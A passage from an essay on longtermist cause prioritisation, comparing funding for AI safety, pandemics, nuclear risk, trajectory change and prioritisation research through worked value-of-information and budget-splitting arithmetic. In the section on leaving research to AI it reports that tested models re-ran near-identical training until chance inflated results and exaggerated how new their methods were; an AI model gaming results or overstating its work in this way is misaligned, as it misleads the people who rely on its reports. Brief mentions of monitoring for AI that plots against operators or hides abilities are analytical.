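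Thorstad suggests that these doubts may also make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive relative to longtermist causes. The effect depends on what happens after this century. If later risk falls to 0.1% a century, a 10% cut in this century's total risk is worth about 17 times the value of a century like this one when the risk is one in six, and about eight times when it is one in 12. The lower risk roughly halves the value of the work, so a longtermist wouldn't return to ordinary charity because of this paper alone, but might if they also accepted Thorstad's other doubts, particularly about whether later centuries will be safe.

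### Pandemics and nuclear war

Even if AI is the largest risk, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. With logarithmic returns, its value is proportional to the size of the risk times the share of it that doubling spending would remove, divided by current spending. On Ord's figures, AI is three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics. If doubling spending would remove the same share of each risk, AI safety remains the better choice until it receives three times as much money as work on the worst pandemics. If doubling spending would remove 10% of the risk from pandemics but only 5% of the risk from AI, the next dollar does equal good in either area when AI safety receives one and a half times as much.

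AI safety has been receiving large amounts of money. Thorstad mentions that one charity, the Future of Life Institute, received over $600 million to work on existential risk from AI. A foundation entering the field after such a donation should expect the obvious projects to be funded already, though it may still find neglected ones, such as work by evaluators who are independent of the companies they assess.

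Biosecurity also has a practical advantage, because people know what would help. Good masks and germ-killing ultraviolet light protect against natural diseases, laboratory leaks and pathogens designed with AI. They work whether or not AI companies cooperate, and engineers can measure whether a mask filters the air. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a new alignment technique will work on a superintelligence. An organisation that distrusts speculative arguments could reasonably prefer to work on a smaller risk that it knows how to reduce.

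On the other hand, governments have more reason to pay for pandemic protection, since it benefits their own citizens within a few years. The chance that another species would replace humanity also lowers the value of preventing a pandemic. If that chance were 60%, as in the earlier example, the break-even spending ratio would rise from 3 to about 7.5.

Spending on nuclear risk is harder to justify. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000, a hundredth of the risk from AI. If both were equally tractable, AI safety would need a hundred times as much money before the next dollar did equal good in either field. But Ord's estimate covers only wars that would themselves destroy humanity's potential. McAleese notes that war could also increase the risk from AI, for instance if governments at war rushed to deploy untested systems. Diplomacy that keeps the United States and China at peace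 would then reduce both risks, so a longtermist funder has more reason to support it than to support projects that would only make a limited nuclear war less deadly.

These comparisons support giving AI the largest share of the money for existential risk, with a substantial programme on engineered pandemics and a smaller one on relations between nuclear powers. Some biosecurity projects may still deserve funding before some AI projects, because an excellent programme to stockpile protective equipment could easily do more good than a mediocre fellowship in AI safety.

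### Averting takeover and shaping what follows

"AI work" also includes projects with different aims. A funder can separate them by imagining that no AI system would ever try to seize power. In that world, monitoring for AI systems that plot against their operators would achieve almost nothing, and neither would research on whether a model is hiding its abilities, so the value of both comes mainly from averting takeover. But rules that stop a company's chief executive from using AI to control a government would still matter, as would laws on the treatment of digital minds and decisions about which values AI advisers should have. Those projects mainly shape what happens after advanced AI arrives.

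Stopping a chief executive's coup could also avert an existential catastrophe, if the resulting regime would permanently destroy most of the future's value. This differs from averting an AI takeover because the danger comes from people whose AI does exactly what they want. This work needs constitutional lawyers and security experts more than machine learning researchers.

The two kinds of work can conflict. A technique that made AI perfectly obedient would prevent an AI takeover, but it would also give a would-be dictator an army that never refused an order. Suppose, for illustration, that the technique lowered the risk of a worthless future under AI by one percentage point and raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by half a point. If the dictatorship would make the future 40% worse, the technique would gain 1% of the future's value and lose 0.2%, so it would still be worth developing.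 If it raised the chance of dictatorship by three points, the loss would be 1.2% and it would not be worth developing. The team could avoid much of the harm by training models to accept correction and shutdown but refuse to help anyone seize power illegally.

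## What cause prioritisation research is worth

The estimates that a longtermist organisation needs are very uncertain. For example, the relative scale of Flourishing and Surviving varies by a factor of about 5,000 across the values of S and F that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable. The organisation could make grants using the figures it finds most plausible, or pay someone to find better ones. Better figures are worth paying for only if they lead somebody to spend money or time differently.

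### The value of information

Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose a foundation has 100 units of money and can fund either of two projects. Project A returns 1 unit of good for each unit of money. Project B has a 20% chance of returning 4 and otherwise returns nothing, so its expected return is 0.8. Without research, the foundation should choose A, which yields 100 units of good.

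Now suppose that research could establish whether B works before the foundation makes its grant. There is a 20% chance that B works, in which case the foundation gives everything to B and gets 400. Otherwise it gives everything to A and gets 100. The expected yield is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 100 = 160, or 1.6 units of good per unit of money. The foundation could therefore spend up to 37.5 units, over a third of its budget, on the research and still do as well as before, because 62.5 × 1.6 = 100. This is true even though the research will probably just confirm the original choice.

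Real research can be wrong, and funders don't always act on it. The table shows the most the foundation should pay for research that is equally likely to be right whether or not B works, if the foundation would allocate only 30% of the money according to the finding (perhaps because it has promised the rest to existing grantees).

| Reliability of the research | If all the money would follow | If 30% of the money would follow |
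|---|---|---|
| Always right | 37.5 | 15 |
| Right 80% of the time | 24 | 9 |
| Right 60% of the time | 4 | 1 |
| Right 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |

Research that is right 60% of the time is worth so little because a finding in B's favour would only raise the chance that B works from 20% to about 27%, just above the 25% at which B becomes the better choice. If the research is right less than 57% of the time, no finding would justify changing the grant, so the foundation should pay nothing for it.

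Research is also worth much only if the foundation is unsure whether A or B is better. Perfect research would be worth about 3 units if B had a 1% chance of working, and a quarter of a unit if B had a 99% chance. Its value peaks at about 43 units when the chance is 25%, because A and B then look equally good.

Finally, the research is worth less the longer it takes. If the foundation spends its budget evenly over five years and the research takes two years, the finding can guide only the last 60 units. The expected gain, before subtracting the cost of the research, falls from 60 to 36. If the research takes four years, the gain is only 12.

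*Prioritization when size matters*, a forum post based on advice for major donors, recommends choosing what to investigate partly by how much the assessment might change, because an option that turns out to be great can absorb a lot of money. In the post's example, a foundation compares two options, A and B. It should study B, even though B looks worse, because learning that A returns 0.9 or 1.1 would not change the foundation's decision.

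### Questions that research could settle

80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research*, an older profile of the field, argues that even an unsuccessful attempt at a large, systematic comparison of causes would teach people something, because nobody had yet made one. But a disagreement is worth resolving only if the answer could change a decision. Suppose a funder accepts Ord's estimate of a one in 30 risk from engineered pandemics and thinks that a million dollars would reduce either that risk or the risk from AI by the same proportion. It should then fund AI safety first whether the risk from AI is 5% or 50%, since both are higher than one in 30, so a study that narrowed that range would be worth nothing to it. A study of which risk the million would reduce by a larger proportion could easily reverse its decision.

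Researchers can answer some useful questions within months, such as how much other funders spend on biosecurity or how often governments have renewed treaties with expiry dates. Philosophical questions, such as how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous good, are harder. Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) and Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024), both published at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in Oxford, address this question. A funder who reads both will understand the problem better, but will still have to decide how much weight to give that chance.

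Philosophers can sometimes help funders without agreeing on the deepest questions. For example, anyone can check the algebra behind Thorstad's result about existential risk that never falls. The result gives funders a reason to reconsider if they had assumed that higher risk makes reducing it more valuable.

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes a further problem with comparing causes. Some estimates come from far more uncertain models than others, and uncertainty grows as forecasts reach further ahead. Someone who weights estimates by their reliability may therefore give less and less weight to longer-term ones. A funder that instead takes every estimate at face value and picks the highest will often pick the one with the largest error. Comparing a vaccine programme with a space treaty therefore requires a correction for differences in uncertainty, and the size of that correction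 is a matter of judgement.

### How many people do this work

In 2025 Rethink Priorities tried to count the people who do prioritisation research in and around the effective altruism movement. It distinguished three types of work:

- Within-cause prioritisation ranks interventions that address one problem, such as bed nets and malaria vaccines.
- Cause prioritisation ranks whole problems, such as global health and existential risk.
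- Cross-cause prioritisation ranks particular interventions across problems, such as a vaccine programme and an AI safety project.

The researchers chose ten organisations and estimated how many full-time posts each devoted to each type. They used staff lists and, in several cases, also spoke briefly with the organisation. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

| Organisation | Within one cause | Between whole causes | Between interventions across causes |
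|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Five others | 33 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Share of all posts | 89% | 9% | 2% |

GPI accounted for 15.8 of the roughly 19.5 posts that compared whole causes, and it closed at the end of July 2025, a few months after the count. Without GPI, such posts fall from 9% of the total to below 2%.

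GPI opened in 2018 to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good. It brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists, held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists. Much of the academic debate about longtermism came out of it, including *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Tarsney's model of effects that fade and Thorstad's criticisms of the value of reducing existential risk. GPI gives no reason on its website for closing, but it expects interested researchers to continue parts of its work.

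Coefficient Giving wound down its cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks in mid-2025, and its team on broad worldview questions ended later that year when its members left for other jobs. Its separate prioritisation team for global health and wellbeing still had an interim lead researcher in July 2025, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2025). Among organisations that work on longtermist questions, Rethink Priorities still builds models that compare causes, and Forethought compares survival with the quality of the future.

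### What the count leaves out

The count is a poor guide to what longtermists need, partly because it includes people with other aims. GiveWell's 39 researchers, for example, look for the best charities in global health and would never have compared pandemics with AI takeover. But excluding such people does not remove the imbalance. Without GiveWell, the other organisations that work only on global health or animals, and the staff on those subjects at Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, about 81% of posts are within causes, 16% between causes and 3% across them. Excluding GPI's posts as well raises the within-cause share to about 93%.

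Counting GiveWell's current staff also misses a kind of cause prioritisation it did earlier. A commenter on the count pointed out that GiveWell had looked at standard charitable causes such as education, found them unpromising and quickly settled on global poverty.

The count also defines prioritisation broadly. It includes 45 grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and nearly all the researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, many of whom study the dangers of AI but do not rank priorities. It puts 80,000 Hours' five posts in the within-cause column because the charity had just decided to concentrate on AI.

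A more serious problem for longtermists is that the count treats global catastrophic risks as a single cause. A researcher who compares work on AI takeover with work on laws on digital minds could be counted as doing within-cause research, although longtermist organisations need this sort of comparison. Another commenter noted that if people followed MacAskill's suggestion to treat AI safety, AI welfare and AI-enabled coups as separate causes, more work would count as comparing causes. Rethink Priorities replied that a movement in which nobody looks beyond a single cause area isn't doing any broader cause prioritisation. That is fair, but many longtermists have already decided that AI matters most and mainly need help choosing between kinds of AI work.

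A small share also does not show that there is too little of this research. An organisation that has chosen AI safety may have hundreds of grants to compare, and it needs people who know the field well. The absolute numbers are more worrying. With GPI gone, the other nine organisations had fewer than eight full-time posts between them for comparing causes, or interventions across causes, so losing two or three people could end a whole line of research.

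### Hilton's complaint

People had noticed the shortage five years earlier. Hilton had run the effective altruism community in London and then worked on policy for future generations in the UK Parliament. In *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* (2020), Hilton gave the movement marks out of ten for five kinds of research:

| Kind of research | Mark |
|---|---|
| Basic investigations and comparisons of many causes | 5 |
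| Priorities under different ethical views | 0 |
| Priorities for people with political power or influence instead of money | 2 |
| Evidence on policy change and long-run effects in global development | 1 |
| Practical evidence on how to improve the long-term future | 6 |

The total was 14 out of 50. Hilton was particularly unhappy that so few people had compared the options open to someone who works in policy. Even if top programmers should work on AI alignment, a good civil servant might do more for the long-term future in nuclear non-proliferation or the design of institutions than in AI policy.

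These marks were personal judgements. Hilton read organisations' plans and research agendas but didn't interview their staff, and a commenter replied that much of the best prioritisation research is in private documents. If so, the shortage is smaller than it looks from outside, but other funders can't use that research and critics can't correct it.

Rethink Priorities' count doesn't show that anyone had filled the gap by 2025. Hilton already knew about GPI and thought its philosophy papers useful but too slow to guide decisions. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that GPI generally didn't compare causes by name, so people working on the foundations of such comparisons held most of the posts in the "between whole causes" column. There has been more progress on ethical views. Hilton gave no marks there, but the model behind Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund can now combine rival views.

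### Whether money would follow the findings

Hilton's main explanation for the shortage was that independent researchers have no clear way to turn their conclusions into better spending. A big funder can move its own money and 80,000 Hours can advise its readers, but a new research group has to do the research and also persuade someone else to act on it. Let's Fund, for example, had done useful research but struggled to show that it could move money. Hilton suggested, as one remedy, that a large funder commit in advance to using the results.

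*A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders*, by Rethink Priorities, gives the example of a funder that spends $1 million a year on programmes that buy a year of healthy life for $1,000, when better ones would do it for $100. A study costing about $115,000 has a 90% chance of recommending a change, and the funder has a 30% chance of following the recommendation. If the study brings the change forward by only one year, it gains about 2,260 years of healthy life in expectation, at roughly $50 each.

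Giving the $115,000 directly to the better programmes would buy about 1,150 years, so the research does almost twice as much good. If the funder had a 15% chance of acting on the research instead of 30%, the two options would do about the same amount of good. The 30% is an assumption, and Rethink Priorities says it is very hard to know in advance whether a funder will follow advice.

The model also shows that moving a mediocre funder to a middling programme can do more good than helping an excellent funder improve slightly. In animal welfare, moving a given sum from programmes that cost $20 per unit of good to ones that cost $10 gains 50% more good than moving it from $6 to $5. This gives longtermists a reason to study government spending on pandemics, since government budgets are large and few officials choose projects by their effect on existential risk. But the model leaves out the cost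 of closing old programmes and starting new ones, which could be high for a government. It also suits research on particular interventions much better than research on foundational questions, such as how to discount the future.

The amount of money that research could redirect matters as much as the chance of redirecting it. Even on the favourable assumptions of the first example, where perfect research is worth 37.5% of the budget, the $700,000 Cross-Cause Fund would justify only about $260,000 of research, which would pay for less than a year and a half of one Rethink Priorities researcher's time. A foundation that gives away $100 million could justify about $600,000 of perfect research even if only 1% of its money would follow the finding. A small organisation should therefore rarely pay for its own studies of broad questions, and would do better to use published work or share the cost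 with others.

Access to a large budget isn't enough either. Coefficient Giving's team for catastrophic risks worked inside one of the largest funders in the field, but its last leader said it had never really found its role. The staff who ran each grant programme had more expertise and better contacts, so the team mostly helped them with particular projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. The organisation's leaders decided the team wasn't on track to answer their most important strategic questions. This is evidence against having a separate team of generalists, but weaker evidence about the value of comparing causes, because the team did little of that.

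Donors can also commit their money to one cause before they see any research comparing causes. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports longtermist projects, are closing it, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds, which hosted it, has opened a Transformative AI Fund for early projects that reduce risks from powerful AI. A study that favoured vaccines over AI safety could have changed the old fund's grants, but the new fund pays only for AI work.

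New donors may be easier to influence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) mentions that Anthropic recently had a very successful stock-market listing. If some of its employees decide to give away part of their wealth, they won't yet have specialist staff or long-standing grantees to consider. A clear comparison of causes published before they choose could matter more than a better one published a few years later.

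### Whether there is time

*How should we prioritize cause prioritization* describes doing more cause prioritisation research as a choice to act later instead of now. That looks like a bad choice if AGI is coming soon, because academic research is slow. Pettigrew's paper on risk aversion circulated in 2022 but didn't appear in a journal until 2024, and GPI left many of its questions open after seven years. If a funder saves its money until the answers arrive, the best chance to influence AI might have passed.

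The opposite argument is that research is most urgent just before an irreversible decision. When a choice is reversible, an organisation can often learn by trying it. In the example, the foundation could give B a small grant for a year and see what happens. Nobody can try out a permanent constitution or a permanent division of space, so the research has to come first. If one such decision mattered more than everything else the foundation could fund, research would keep nearly all its value if it finished a month before the decision and almost none if it finished a month after.

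Each argument is right about a different kind of research. Short timelines are a good reason not to found another institute for population ethics, but a much weaker objection to short studies. Rethink Priorities assumes eight weeks per project in two of its examples and five months in another, so one team could finish between seven and 19 such projects in three years. Before a legislature votes on military AI, a short study could compare ways to prevent an AI-enabled coup. Another could help a funder decide whether to support a pause.

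An organisation should also plan for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The median respondent at the 2026 summit thought there was an even chance that it would arrive after 2033. If that is right, slow research that becomes useful only after that date keeps about half its value. A large funder could reasonably pay for some of it, while a small one with a single researcher should probably choose questions that need answers within the next year or two.

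### Leaving the research to AI

Short timelines also raise the possibility that AI will soon do this research faster and more cheaply than people can. AI is improving very quickly, especially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Most prioritisation research is open-ended. For example, nobody will be able to check next year whether a grant for space law did more for the long-term future than a grant for alignment.

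In November 2026 METR published new tests of the skills needed for AI research, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Two of the tests required judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. A funder would want something very close to this second skill from an AI adviser on longtermism.

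*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a more demanding test. The researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer them. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but the design is good because the agents couldn't have read the answers.

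*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made their results look better, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models couldn't fully match the published method's results, even with prior knowledge of it. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet".

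Exaggeration is especially harmful in prioritisation. Someone can check a model's report of a training result by running the training again, but a funder can't rerun the next thousand years to check a forecast about lock-in. Cheap research is also worth little if it is unreliable. In the first example, suppose a human study costs 10 units and is right 80% of the time, while an AI study costs 1 unit and is right 60% of the time. The foundation can expect a yield of about 119 with the human study and about 103 with the AI study, which is barely more than the 100 it can expect with no research.

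These results may go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago, and some of the models tested already have successors. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology suggests that more targeted training might overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgement, and plans regular tests to see how quickly that happens. But models are harder to train on tasks where nobody can define success, and people disagree about what counts as a good answer in population ethics.

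For now, an organisation can use AI to search for studies, write the code for a cost-effectiveness model, check the arithmetic and test whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions, because people can verify most of that work. People should still choose the questions and the moral weights, and decide whether an argument is good enough to justify moving money. An organisation could also adapt the test that used unpublished papers to its own research. Whenever its researchers finish a comparison, they could give an AI system the same question before publishing their answer, then grade the AI's answer. After ten or twenty comparisons, the organisation would know which parts of the work it could safely hand over.

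## Dividing one budget among the four

How much good the next dollar does depends on how large a risk is, how long a reform would last or how useful research would be. If returns are logarithmic, an organisation can combine its estimates of these into a single weight for each aim. This weight is the k in the earlier formula, where the next dollar does k ÷ R units of good if the field already spends R. An aim has a high weight if a lot is at stake and extra effort can achieve a good part of it.

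This example uses weights of 50 for AI safety, 20 for other existential risks, 20 for trajectory change and 10 for cause prioritisation research. The numbers are only meant to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them.

### The best split for the whole field

Imagine that one person controls all the money in the field, $100 million a year. The total good is then

50 × ln(a) + 20 × ln(b) + 20 × ln(c) + 10 × ln(d)

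where a, b, c and d are the millions that go to each aim, in the same order. The total is highest when moving a dollar from one aim to another would gain nothing, so the next dollar has to do equal good everywhere. That means 50/a = 20/b = 20/c = 10/d, which holds only if spending is proportional to weight. The best split is $50 million, $20 million, $20 million and $10 million.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives a rough ideal split for the effective altruism community, based on judgement. It puts 40% into the most effective area, 23% into the next one or two, 12% into global priorities research, 15% into neglected areas that might turn out to be the best, and 10% into areas with a high chance of success. 80,000 Hours warns that each figure could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

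### Why one organisation should not copy it

Now suppose that the field already spends its $100 million like this:

| | AI safety | Other existential risks | Trajectory change | Cause prioritisation research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Current spending, $ million | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Good done per extra $ million | 0.625 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The next dollar should go to trajectory change, even though AI safety has the highest weight. AI safety has two and a half times the weight of trajectory change but already gets 16 times the money. A new organisation with $1 million would do about 3.6 units of good by spending it all on trajectory change, but only about 1.7 by dividing it in the proportions that would be ideal for the whole field.

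A much larger newcomer would have to diversify. Its first $5 million would go to trajectory change, which would reduce the value of the next million there to 2. It would then divide its money among trajectory change, other existential risks and research in the ratio 2:2:1. It would have to spend $60 million before AI safety was worth funding.

*Dialogue on Donation Splitting* applies the same reasoning to people who give less than $100,000 a year. They should split their donations only if their own gifts would make the best charity's next dollar less useful than the second-best charity's, and gifts of that size probably wouldn't. An exception might be a charity whose best programme needs only $50,000.

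The answer can change quickly. If trajectory change had a weight of 8 instead of 20, an extra million there would do 1.6 units of good, and other existential risks or research would be the better choice. The same would be true if a new foundation raised spending on trajectory change from $5 million to $20 million, because the next million would then do only 1 unit. (The fall might be gentler in such a young field. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study of research fields that found a square-root pattern in new ones, in which case the next million would still do 2 units.)

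AI safety would beat trajectory change only if its weight were more than 16 times as high. That is possible, since reasonable estimates of the relative scale of Surviving and Flourishing differ by far more than a factor of 16.

The field's spending is also evidence about the weights. Perhaps experienced funders put 80% into AI safety because it deserves 80%. If they were exactly right, the weights would be 80, 10, 5 and 5, and an extra million would do 1 unit of good in any of the four areas. An organisation that trusts its own weights and the field's equally could average them, which gives 65, 15, 12.5 and 7.5. Trajectory change would still come first, at 2.5 units per extra million, but its lead over the two areas tied for second would shrink from 2 units to 1.

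### How other funders respond

So far the example has assumed that everyone else's spending stays the same, which 80,000 Hours calls "single-player" thinking. This approach works well when other donors give for emotional reasons and won't react, but not in a small field whose funders share information.

Suppose that for every dollar the organisation gives to trajectory change, a large funder withdraws 60 cents and moves it to AI safety. An extra million dollars for trajectory change then does 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.625, or just under 2 units of good, which is no better than supporting work on other existential risks. If the large funder moved the 60 cents to other existential risks instead, the extra million would do 2.8 units. So it helps to know where the funder would move its money, and a small organisation can often find out by asking.

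In some areas, other funders may have no money to withdraw. Forethought noted in 2025 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded work on AI takeover and pandemics but would not want to fund many of the areas that might improve futures in which humanity survives. Private money was therefore especially valuable in the areas Open Philanthropy would not want to fund.

*Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* turns this into a general strategy for small donors. One commenter found it uncooperative and compared it to one manager of a shared fund buying bonds because the others had put everything into stocks. The other managers may have had good reasons, and they could respond by moving their own money again.

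If every donor waits for somebody else to fund a good project, its leaders spend months raising money. 80,000 Hours suggests that interested donors each cover a share of the gap in proportion to their annual giving, up to half the charity's budget. Alternatively, donors could fund anything that clearly meets an agreed standard. That suits donors who specialise, because an expert on space law could judge a project against the standard without comparing it with every vaccine grant.

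### Skills, fixed costs and overlapping aims

The weights describe an average project by an average team. A group of biosecurity experts might achieve three times as much per dollar on pandemics as an average team. Its next million dollars would then do 6 units of good there, more than the 4 an average team could achieve on trajectory change. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, who chose to work on biological risks partly because he had studied medicine. Someone with his background might do more good in that field than by retraining in machine learning, even if AI is the bigger danger.

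What colleagues could do instead also matters. 80,000 Hours imagines someone who is good at software engineering and average at running a charity's operations. If the only other candidate for the operations job could earn a fortune in finance and donate it, the engineer should take the operations job.

New programmes have fixed costs too. Suppose an organisation already has a team working on other existential risks, and recruiting a trajectory team would cost $300,000 before it achieved anything. The new team would be the better choice only if the organisation had more than $600,000 to spend. With $1 million, it would produce about 2.6 units of good, against 1.9 from the existing team, and with $500,000, about 0.8 against 1.

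A project that serves several aims can do more good than a specialised one, even if it isn't the best at any of them. If work against AI-enabled coups did three-quarters as much for trajectory change as a typical trajectory project, and three-quarters as much for other existential risks as a typical project there, an extra million would do 3 units of good through the first and 1.5 through the second. The total of 4.5 is more than the 4 units from a typical trajectory project. An organisation that sorted grants under four headings and compared them only within each heading might still reject the work, because it does less than a typical project under either one.

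Cause prioritisation research fits the formula worst. Its value comes mostly from moving other people's money, so its weight depends on how badly the field divides that money now. Moving from the current split to the ideal one would gain about 25 units a year, as much as raising every budget by 28%. Research that persuaded everyone to make that move would be extremely valuable, but it would be worth nothing if the split were already ideal.

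### Spending now or later

An organisation can also invest its money and spend it later. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think it very plausible that some additional saving for the distant future would do good, because investments may grow faster than good opportunities disappear. The risks are that a government seizes the fund, its future managers have worse aims, or people need less help by the time the money is spent. If AGI is close, that would be another reason to spend soon.

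New donors are expected soon, which also favours spending now. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list.

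Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that donors should therefore give sooner. In the example, $1 million spent on trajectory change today does about 3.6 units of good. Invested for two years at 5%, it grows to $1.1 million. If new donors have raised annual spending on trajectory change to $20 million by then, it will do only about 1.1 units. But if the new donors care only about AI safety, it will do about 4 units, and waiting does no harm unless something important happens in the meantime.

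Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Anthropic's value could collapse or its employees could spend the money on themselves, and much of what they do give may go to global health or animals. The safest conclusion is that an organisation shouldn't save money for a cause that rich new donors are likely to favour. *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* drops its author's earlier suggestion to save and also recommends founding new organisations that could use the money well. A good founder may be more valuable than another donor in a field with more money than projects.

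### Maximising expected value across moral theories

Some of the uncertainty about the weights is moral. A utilitarian and someone with a suffering-focused view would give survival very different weights even if they agreed on all the facts. One way to handle this is to treat moral theories like possible states of the world and choose the option with the highest expected value across them.

Suppose a funder is 60% confident in standard utilitarianism and 40% confident in a suffering-focused view. On the utilitarian view, a million dollars is worth 100 units if spent on survival and 50 if spent on trajectory change. On the suffering-focused view, it is worth −20 if spent on survival and 40 if spent on trajectory change. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 for survival and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 for trajectory change. A funder with a small budget should therefore give all of it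 to survival, probably to AI safety.

The main objection is that the two theories have no common unit. If one unit on the suffering-focused view matters as much as two utilitarian units, survival scores 44 and trajectory change 62, so the funder should favour trajectory change instead. As with Dichotomy, the answer depends on how the funder compares value across theories, and a theory with extreme stakes can outweigh the others. Moral philosophy is therefore one of the more valuable kinds of cause prioritisation research, since a funder that changes its mind about the exchange rate between theories may have to reverse its whole budget.

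*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* derives two rules for dividing money between two causes. The first maximises expected value by giving everything to one cause, and the second limits the worst possible loss by splitting the money equally. The choice between them depends partly on how much one fears being wrong.

### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews, its term for sets of assumptions about what matters morally and how people can bring about change. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving thinks there may be no neutral scale for comparing them, so it sets each worldview's budget according to how credible that worldview seems overall. The budgets needn't be equal, as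 it stressed when it first explained the idea in 2016.

Coefficient Giving accepts that this policy does not do the most good by any single standard. It also concedes that philanthropists can take more risks than investors, because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. Its more practical argument is that each worldview has a limited number of excellent projects, so a very large funder that backed only one worldview would end up funding mediocre projects. That argument hardly applies to small donors, and Coefficient Giving says it can make sense for them to focus on a single area.

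Most of the four longtermist aims fall under a single Coefficient Giving category, global catastrophic risks, so its categories don't settle how to choose between them. A longtermist organisation would need narrower worldviews. It might assign half its budget to the view that nearly all futures in which humanity survives will be very good, and spend that half on AI safety and pandemics. Another 30% could go to the view that groups with different values will divide up the future, which favours work on institutions and space. The last 20% could go to a suffering-focused view and pay for work against tyranny and the abuse of digital minds. All three budgets could contribute to cause prioritisation research.

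The main objection comes from Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Fixed budgets can leave out changes that would be better by everyone's standards. Suppose a survival manager and a trajectory manager each have $1 million and can choose between two projects:

| Project | Value for survival | Value for trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Survival manager: test AI models | 10 | 0 |
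| Survival manager: prevent AI-enabled coups | 9 | 8 |
| Trajectory manager: draft space law | 0 | 10 |
| Trajectory manager: negotiate limits on military AI | 8 | 9 |

Each aim gets 10 if each manager picks the project that is best by their own standard, but 17 if both agree to pick their second choice. Sempere thinks more elaborate systems could probably fix this flaw by letting managers trade across worldviews, but he regards such fixes as "hacks" and suspects a deeper problem. Finding good trades also requires the comparisons across causes that separate budgets were supposed to avoid. But two managers can agree that a swap benefits both without agreeing on how to weigh their values against each other, so the objection is stronger against rigid budgets than against separate ones.

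### Projects that look good on many views

An organisation could instead look for projects that do well on most plausible views and badly on none. Work against permanent tyranny is a strong candidate, because it appeals to utilitarians, to people who mainly want to prevent suffering and to those who dislike risk. Diplomacy between nuclear powers is another. Pandemic protection looks excellent on most views, but not to someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness. AI safety does well if it prevents AI from causing suffering as well as extinction, but much less well if it mainly makes AI obey whoever owns it. Among trajectory projects, protecting digital minds from cruelty does well. Short studies that might change a large decision look reasonable on nearly every view.

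This approach avoids having to compare moral theories, but it is easy to abuse. Almost any project looks bad on some view, so the organisation has to decide which views to count. It might also reject a project with enormous expected value because the project looks slightly bad on a theory the organisation barely believes.

Popular aims also tend to have plenty of money already. Greaves and Tarsney make this point about better education, peace and other broad goals that would reduce existential risk indirectly. These goals benefit people now, so governments and other donors already fund work on them, and it is hard to make further progress by spending more. But more money could still achieve a lot in some of these areas, such as long-range forecasting and weak health systems in poor countries.

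### Cluelessness

All these methods assume that people can at least tell whether a project's long-run effects would be good or bad. Philosophers call the inability to tell "cluelessness". Faster economic growth, for example, might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, as Aschenbrenner argues. But it could also bring AGI sooner, before the governments and companies that build it have developed better values. Greaves and Tarsney find it unclear whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk on balance.

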